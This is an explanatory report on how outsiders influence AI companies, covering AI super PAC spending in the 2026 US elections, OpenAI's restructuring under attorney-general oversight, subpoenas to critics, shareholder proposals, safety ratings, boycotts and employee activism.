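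Peaceful law-breaking is harder to judge. Civil rights protesters broke the law too, and Wasow found that they gained most when others attacked them. But a blockade of an AI company's office shows the public less than a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter did, because the protesters don't consider the law they are breaking unjust.

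## What did election spending on AI achieve in 2026?

Election spending on AI probably decided few congressional races in 2026, and there is little evidence so far that it made legislators more cautious. Groups on both sides spent heavily on the 3 November elections and the primaries before them.

Election spending can influence policy by helping allies win or defeating opponents. It can also deter legislators who are never attacked, if they see a colleague lose and decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk. When this works, it costs little per legislator, because one expensive defeat may worry hundreds of them.

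In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan model an interest group that can threaten to fund a legislator's opponent if the legislator votes against its wishes. If the legislator gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so campaign records show only part of its influence. The model also predicts that groups seeking a narrow benefit will give mainly to candidates who will win easily, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections from the 1980s.

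### The crypto industry's example

AI donors copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 it supported crypto-friendly candidates in both parties and attacked the industry's critics. The crypto industry spent about $130 million on that year's elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) says Fairshake alone spent $200 million, but that is probably closer to what it raised.

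Fairshake spent the most in Ohio, $40 million, and took credit when the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat there. Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Fairshake also spent about $10 million each on two Democrats who won Senate seats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego.

Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a steady value, and CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending. But Republicans also won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, and Trump had campaigned as a supporter of crypto, so the law might have passed without Fairshake.

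### Who paid for the AI campaigns

**Leading the Future**, which started in August 2025, supports candidates who want light national rules instead of differing state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. It has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big.

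**Public First** supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) says that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, so the company seems to have given more since.

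**Guardrails Alliance** started in June 2026 with support from tech workers and opposes candidates backed by Leading the Future. It and its 501(c)(4) had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Meta announced $65 million for its own super PACs, which focus on state elections.

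These groups are less clearly outsiders because they take money from AI companies and their executives, and any new rules would bind those companies. Anthropic forbade Public First to spend its gift on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That restriction has a limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's educational work frees more of its other money for elections.

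### How much did they spend?

Published totals range from $48 million to more than $200 million because they count different things. The highest are for money raised. CNBC reported that the two main networks had raised more than $200 million by early July. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. Leading the Future expected a second gift of $25 million from Brockman, but he cancelled it.

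NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own count, more than $63 million. Those figures add up to more than $117 million. White's total from official filings is only $79 million, although it covers every AI super PAC. She counts only spending for or against House and Senate candidates, so her figure excludes the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. The networks' totals may also include staff, polling and advertisements about issues, but the published figures don't explain the whole gap.

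Curi's lower figure of $48 million covers only groups and donors who favour regulation, and stops in mid-October.

The filings may be incomplete. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Why the advertisements often left out AI

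Leading the Future planned to talk about immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant not mentioning AI. One of its first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas. It called him a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about investment in American technology, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

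Advertising on other subjects makes sense for a group whose own subject is unpopular. An advertisement about immigration is more likely to help a Republican in a primary than one that praises AI, and the candidate still knows who paid for it. Fairshake had used the same method, although cryptocurrency was easier to defend. Few Americans own it, while anger about AI was spreading in both parties, as Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

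If a candidate wins after a campaign about immigration, the result isn't evidence that voters want light rules for AI, and the candidate may not have promised them.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was one of many candidates and far behind when Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. Weigel thought the attack helped Bores by making him better known.

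Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had wanted a stronger RAISE Act than the one the governor signed, according to CNBC. The group says it supports the signed version. It spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for the two networks, based on official records, is slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher. The industry's $8 million may have hurt Bores, but he had nearly twice as much on his side, so the result is poor evidence that such spending can defeat a candidate. Even if it did, Leading the Future didn't get a clear opponent of regulation in his place, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

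The super PAC also lost support because of the victory. Brockman cancelled his second gift after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First also spent $600,000 against Rutinel's opponent, the Republican congressman Gabe Evans. A super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had already spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary.

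Congress gains two members who know how to write an AI law, but we can't tell whether the spending got them elected. Wiener ran in San Francisco, which reliably elects Democrats. Rutinel made AI regulation central to his campaign, but he also ran against a Republican in a very bad year for Republicans.

Leading the Future's largest general-election effort failed. American Mission and a related super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit reported $4.1 million, perhaps because it left out some late or related spending. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

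| Network | Reported money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million spent | 41 or 42 of 48 candidates won |
| Public First | Over $63 million spent | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million raised by mid-October | At least three of the candidates it opposed lost |

NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided. One was the Mississippi Senate race, which Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). The final number is 41 or 42, depending on the other race.

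Guardrails Alliance had announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Two of them, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jimmy Gomez in California, lost, as did Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom the group also opposed. But all three results fit the national mood, since Flint and Buckhout were Republicans and Gomez lost to a candidate on his left.

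### Why the win rates say little

At least 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59 per cent of Public First's. These rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who have an even chance, it can expect 38 winners from the first set and four from the second. Those 42 wins out of 48 would roughly match Leading the Future's record, even if the group's spending changed no votes.

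Fairshake's record shows the same effect in real races. In 2026 it told a newsletter that its candidates had won about 92 per cent of their races. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

White made a similar split for crypto and AI money combined. She counted a general-election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a forecasting newsletter, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. For primaries, she used polls. Of the 171 contests in which the groups had spent money by election day, 105 (61 per cent) were safe bets, and these received 18 per cent of the money. The 44 competitive contests received 72 per cent.

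The side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive general-election races that had a result by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the money in those races came from the crypto industry, including $64 million in Ohio, where Brown won back a seat in the Senate. Three of the 12 races had only crypto money.

That leaves nine races with AI money. The AI groups' side lost six and won two, and in the ninth the groups spent on opposite sides. Public First backed both winners, Rutinel and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. It spent on Ricketts only in his primary, and the amount was tiny compared with the $13.5 million that Fairshake spent against his opponent in the general election.

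These results probably had more to do with party than with AI. Democrats gained nine Senate seats amid anger about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Stan cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. For example, Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November even though his district had been redrawn to favour his party.

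Much larger spending did not overcome the swing either. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Public First's lower win rate therefore isn't good evidence that its advertising was worse than Leading the Future's.

### Can campaign spending change how people vote?

Experiments give little reason to expect campaigning to change many votes in a general election. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. These compared voters whom a campaign had contacted, for instance by canvassing or post, with similar voters it had not. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose.

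They did find effects in unusual cases, such as when a candidate held a very unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who would care about it. Contact long before an election also changed some minds, but the effect faded before people voted.

The experiments are weaker evidence about television advertising, where super PACs spend much of their money. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that advertising won votes in elections from 2000 to 2018, with larger effects in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. AI money could therefore have decided a very close House race, but not one that a candidate won easily.

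Advertising may have more effect in primaries than in general elections, where most people vote for their usual party whatever the advertisements say. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, many voters have never heard of them, and fewer people vote. In a primary with 40,000 voters, a candidate leading by 1,000 votes would lose if 501 of her supporters switched to the runner-up.

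Leading the Future seems to have reasoned this way. It spent $27.4 million on primaries but only $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, according to UA.News and Bot Mutiny. Sledge suggests another reason for the low general-election spending, that AI had become too unpopular for the industry to spend openly in close races. He found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

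Crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, according to an election-night count by White, in *Election results*. Like the other win rates, this is weak evidence that the spending worked, because many of the groups' candidates were already favourites. Crypto groups spent $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she still won by nearly eight points. But AI money could plausibly have decided Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. She won narrowly after Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting her, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

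### Did the money frighten legislators?

Deterrence is hard to observe because a legislator who drops an AI bill out of fear is unlikely to say so. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave money to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he acted because politicians might otherwise feel unable to speak. His worry is not evidence that any politician had kept quiet.

Legislators' public actions don't suggest much fear of election spending. Illinois passed its audit requirement about six months after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, and members of Congress introduced bills to ban superintelligence three months after he lost. Legislators might have done more without the threat of attack, but they clearly didn't all avoid AI regulation.

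Leading the Future's support didn't reliably win candidates over to its positions either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat also supported by the group, stressed the need to preserve innovation, which is closer to its position, though he may already have held that view.

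The industry could still benefit without anyone changing sides in public. A federal AI law will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. If a few senators are grateful or nervous enough to ask for a weaker bill, the group's donors may get much of what they want.

Supporters of regulation now make threats of their own. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Some Republicans, including Florida's outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis, have moved away from Trump's position on AI, possibly because they fear voters more than either side's super PACs.

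An attack that fails can also leave a group with a powerful enemy. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to stop Brown, who will now return to the Senate. Gallego, who benefited from the industry's money in 2024, criticised it for attacking Brown, according to IBTimes UK's *Crypto Bosses Scramble to Court Democrats After Blowing $200M on Midterms*. The industry's main bill had stalled in the Senate in September, before those losses, for lack of 60 votes, so Fairshake's reputation had not been enough to get it through.

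AI companies face a similar risk in the new Congress. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas for technology executives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for laws on data centres, frontier models, cybersecurity and workers. The outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

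Democrats have not agreed on how to organise their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because it would take away some of their authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

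## How can outsiders change the way an AI company is governed?

Only a few people can force an AI company to do something it doesn't want to do. Its board can overrule the chief executive, and whoever controls the voting shares can usually replace the board. A court can order the company to act or to stop if someone with the right to sue brings a case. A state attorney general can investigate the company and take it to court.

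Customers, small investors, staff and journalists have no such power. They can put pressure on the company by cancelling subscriptions, selling shares, resigning or publishing something embarrassing. The company may then change its decision, but it can also accept the damage and carry on.

Outside advocates can work through either group. Their clearest success so far came through two attorneys general, when OpenAI tried to free its business from nonprofit control.

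### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary because donations weren't bringing in enough money. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the subsidiary. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

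In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business. The nonprofit would own some of its shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science, but would no longer control AGI development.

OpenAI said it needed a simpler structure to raise money. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company wrote that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change soon. This put OpenAI under pressure to reach a deal with anyone who could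 block the change.

### Why two states had a say

A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for abandoning its purpose, so enforcement falls mainly to attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which ended the state's review of OpenAI, cites this power as its legal basis.

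The December plan would have ended most of this oversight, because the attorneys general's special powers cover charities, not public benefit corporations. If such a company neglects its public purpose, only large shareholders can sue to enforce it. There was no reported case of a shareholder doing so in the first decade of Delaware's law, according to a May letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and nonprofits against the plan.

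Most AI companies have never had a nonprofit parent, so charity law can't be used against these companies. Advocates can still ask an attorney general to use consumer protection law. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Such an investigation can expose a misleading safety claim, but it doesn't give the state general authority over who controls the company.

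### The campaign against the plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. Encode's brief and the Not For Private Gain letter came later, so they did not prompt the review. They did give her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, arguments and evidence, and showed them that people were watching.

Encode (2024) filed an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now owned a competitor, had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the restructuring until the trial. The public interest is one factor a judge weighs before granting such an order, and Encode argued that nonprofit control protected the public and that no payment could make up for losing it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell publicly supported the brief.

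The judge refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial. OpenAI won the trial in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). The lawsuit never blocked the restructuring, although the risk of losing may have made OpenAI more willing to compromise in 2025.

In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025), Fortune reported. The letter asked them to make OpenAI explain how the plan would serve its mission, and to stop the plan if it removed the nonprofit's control. Its strongest evidence was what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress in 2023. He had said that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and had listed the nonprofit's control and the cap on profits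 among the reasons. The signatories asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

Another coalition, of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, had petitioned Bonta earlier that month. OpenAI replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" and that its legal arguments echoed those of competitors who would profit from the company's downfall.

By then OpenAI had changed its plan. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

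The critics thought the new plan could still leave the nonprofit with little real power. A controlling shareholder can normally choose directors but can't tell them what to do. If the nonprofit fired the company's directors for putting profit before safety, their replacements would have the same legal duty to balance the two and might feel obliged to make the same choice.

In the May letter, Not For Private Gain asked for the mission to come first in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and for a way to enforce this duty. The nonprofit could keep at least its existing powers, or OpenAI could set up other oversight that was equally strong and independent.

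### What the critics won and lost

In late October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to object in return for signed terms. The table compares those terms with the first plan, based mainly on the critics' own assessment, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| What critics wanted to keep | December 2024 plan | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only on safety and security |
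| The nonprofit controls the business | No | It appoints the directors, can remove them, and can veto decisions on safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the signed terms |
| Most directors are independent | No commitment | Yes, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| A cap on investors' profits | Reportedly no | No; the nonprofit gets 26 per cent of the shares and a right to more |
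| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI will help a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first, and stop competing with it | No commitment | In the charter that OpenAI must publish, but not in its certificate of incorporation |

The most important gain was that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This is narrower than what the critics had asked for in May. On everything else, including lobbying, the directors may still weigh the mission against profit.

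The critics' count of 20 concessions makes the victory sound larger than it was, because some of them only preserve or restate what OpenAI already had to do. One paragraph of California's agreement repeats the duties that the nonprofit's directors owe under Delaware law, and another leaves the safety committee's existing authority unchanged. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, which was good for the state but has little to do with safety.

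The terms bind OpenAI, which can't withdraw from the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent. A San Francisco court will settle any dispute. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its own power to appoint directors. Advocates can't enforce these terms, but they can bring evidence of a breach to the attorney general, who has the power to enforce them.

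The nonprofit also got more money. In January 2025, its planned stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation used. It ended up with 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion. Part of this increase came from the rise in OpenAI's value. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, a stake of 9 to 19 per cent would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger share accounts for $35 billion to $85 billion of the increase. The critics aren't sure that this makes up for losing the right to all profits above the cap, because OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to compare the two.

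They also dislike that the nonprofit gets more shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

#### Is the nonprofit really in control?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. Although the board had full legal control, it couldn't enforce its decision against the company's own staff, and it reinstated him within days after almost all of them took his side.

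According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI until October 2026 to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit. Directors on both boards must attend annual training about their separate duties. Because they would have to replace themselves, the nonprofit's power to replace the company's directors will mean little if they think mainly about the company.

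Not For Private Gain also warns that shareholders may remove directors who care too much about the mission. This seems less serious, because removal takes two-thirds of the shareholder vote and shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit uses its 26 per cent to protect a director, removing that director would take about 90 per cent of the other votes. The protection will weaken if the nonprofit's share shrinks as OpenAI issues more stock.

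Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, describes the result as a success for the mission. He writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has a large endowment and has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. He adds that OpenAI made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general, and that these changes improved the company. The critics think the restructuring was still contrary to the mission but much better than the first plan.

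Both sides therefore agree that pressure improved the deal, but they disagree about whose pressure it was. Jennings says her priorities from the start were safety, nonprofit control and fair treatment of the nonprofit, so she might have demanded many of the improvements without any letters. Musk's offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 also made a $30 billion stake look cheap. The advocates probably had most influence on details a busy official might not have thought of, such as writing the mission's priority into the certificate of incorporation.

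### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued all seven as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk and suggested that the recipients had some connection to him. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that the recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute.

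Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received a subpoena from OpenAI in August 2025, Krietzberg wrote in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is fiercely critical of the company, reproduces the nine requests in full. Several were about Musk, such as whether he had helped to found Encode or given it money. But OpenAI also went well beyond Musk, asking Encode to identify all its funders and hand over every document it had about OpenAI's governance or about SB 53, a bill California's legislature was debating at the time.

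Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project received a similar demand, although his group had no part in the lawsuit. He said complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. In his view, OpenAI may have wanted to overwhelm the group with paperwork just before the attorneys general decided.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step. He argued that OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a competitor was backing Encode, because Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding. He said that lawyers normally begin with broad requests and negotiate them down, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He also said that the sheriff's deputy who came to Calvin's home worked for a document delivery firm and had called ahead.

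This is a reasonable explanation for the questions about Musk, since Encode had supported his request for an injunction, but a poor one for the request about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Encode said it had no documents linking it to Musk and refused to hand over its private messages. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection, and by October the deadline for gathering evidence had passed. OpenAI seems to have learned little, but its critics lost time and had to pay lawyers' fees, and Encode had only three full-time staff.

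A small group that challenges a large company should therefore find a lawyer in advance, since Johnston's case shows that it may need one even if it stays out of lawsuits. Groups that talk to company employees should also be careful about promising secrecy, because a court could order them to hand over those messages.

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders in a listed American company can ask it to hold a vote on a proposal of up to 500 words. Most of these votes are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. Strong support still matters because the same investors usually elect the directors and can vote against them the next year.

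Unions and activist investors have used shareholder proposals to press companies on AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The proposals won about 37 per cent of the vote at Apple and 43 per cent at Netflix. Neither passed, but that is a high level of support for proposals the board opposes.

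At Meta, a 2024 proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI won only about 17 per cent of the vote. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes, which leaves other shareholders at most 39 per cent, so at least 43 per cent of their votes must have gone to the proposal. Apple's board might have felt some pressure from that much support, but Zuckerberg can keep Meta's board whatever the other investors think.

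The rules have also moved in companies' favour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, used to decide whether a company could leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot, and in 2024 its staff made Apple hold the vote on AI. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would let companies make most of these decisions themselves in the 2026 voting season. A shareholder who disagreed would have to go to court. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has also questioned whether Delaware companies must accept advisory proposals at all. To submit a proposal in the 2026 season, a shareholder still needed to have held $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one.

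OpenAI and Anthropic have both been planning to sell shares to the public. Outsiders who bought shares could then file proposals, though someone who bought $25,000 of stock on the first day would have to wait a year to do so. Shareholders would find it hard to back a proposal by threatening to vote out directors. Only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it must approve any new shares that would carry a vote in their election. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of the board.

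These arrangements are meant to protect each company's mission from investors who care only about profit, but they also protect the board from investors who want more safety. Securities law may be more useful to advocates than shareholder votes. A listed company must describe its main risks to investors, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. An advocate who finds evidence that a listed company's safety claims are false could take it to the SEC as well as to the press.

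### Ratings and watchdogs

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives AI companies school-style grades. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies from public documents and a survey it sent them. It sorted the evidence into 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, accountability and plans for controlling very powerful AI. A panel of independent experts then gave the grades.

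Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got some form of D. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds humans.

A rating works by making companies easy to compare. A journalist who hasn't read eight safety policies can report that one company got a C+ and another a D, and an engineer with two job offers can consider the grades when choosing between them. The rating also gives the lower-ranked company an easy way to improve its grade, such as publishing a policy it already has.

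OpenAI's grade rose from a D+ in the first edition, in December 2024, to a C+ a year later. This is weak evidence that the index changed OpenAI's behaviour, because the institute had revised the indicators and the panel since the first edition, and new laws and the EU's code were also pushing companies to publish more. No company seems to have publicly named the index as its reason for changing a policy. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so a company with a bad grade can say that an opponent chose the indicators, even though outside experts assigned the grades.

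The Midas Project checks particular promises by comparing old and new versions of companies' safety policies and publishing changes the companies didn't announce. In June 2025 it and the Tech Oversight Project released *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of evidence about OpenAI's leadership and governance. Not For Private Gain later cited the report's section on conflicts of interest when it questioned whether some of OpenAI's "independent" directors were independent. The final terms left that judgement to OpenAI's own board.

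Laws like SB 53 have made this work more valuable, because a company that breaks its published safety plan may now be breaking the law. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing this when it released a coding model without some of the safeguards its plan seemed to require. OpenAI denied it, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the plan's wording was unclear. Only California's attorney general can ask a court for a fine, but his office is unlikely to check every new release against the company's plan, and a watchdog can do that checking for it.

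### Boycotts

QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early 2026, largely to protest a donation by OpenAI's Greg Brockman to a super PAC that supports President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military hours after the government had punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that nearly four times as many Americans as usual uninstalled the ChatGPT app the next day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

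Within days Altman admitted that the agreement had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added wording to rule out surveillance of Americans. This is the best evidence that a boycott has affected an AI company's decision. But OpenAI staff and many journalists were also criticising the agreement, and the company kept the contract. The organisers claimed more than a million supporters, but a pledge on a website doesn't show that someone was paying for ChatGPT or stayed away.

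Even a large boycott would cost OpenAI little compared with its planned spending. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million. In October 2025 it contracted to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). A boycott may do more harm by embarrassing the company in front of its staff or by giving a rival new customers.

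### Helping employees to object

Employees are harder to replace than customers, and they know more about the company. In the best-known case, Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 opposing Project Maven, a contract to use AI to analyse footage from military drones. About a dozen also resigned. Outside the company, hundreds of academics signed an open letter of support, and the press published leaked emails about the contract.

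In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It then published AI principles and promised in them not to build AI for weapons. Few campaigns against a technology company have won so much so quickly, but the Pentagon gave the work to other contractors.

Google removed the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. By then employees had lost some of their influence. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel's government. The company had adopted the principles voluntarily, so it could drop them without anyone's consent, whereas OpenAI needs an attorney general's consent to end its agreement with California.

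Outsiders can also protect employees who want to criticise their company. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused anyway. Within days of the story, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. This change is easier to attribute to outside pressure than most, because it came so quickly and there was no lawsuit or new law to explain it.

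The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The law professor Lawrence Lessig advised them for free, and he later represented 12 former OpenAI employees who asked to file an amicus brief in the Musk case in April 2025. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would remain and that some of the former employees now worked for Anthropic, which already had the structure OpenAI wanted.

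Free legal help matters because an employee who reports a danger may risk their career and valuable shares, while the company can afford the best lawyers. A lawyer can tell the employee which disclosures the law protects, often including complaints to a regulator, and which could breach their contract. Laws such as SB 53 cover only some employees, so many people who see a problem still need this advice before speaking up.

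### When do campaigns against companies work?

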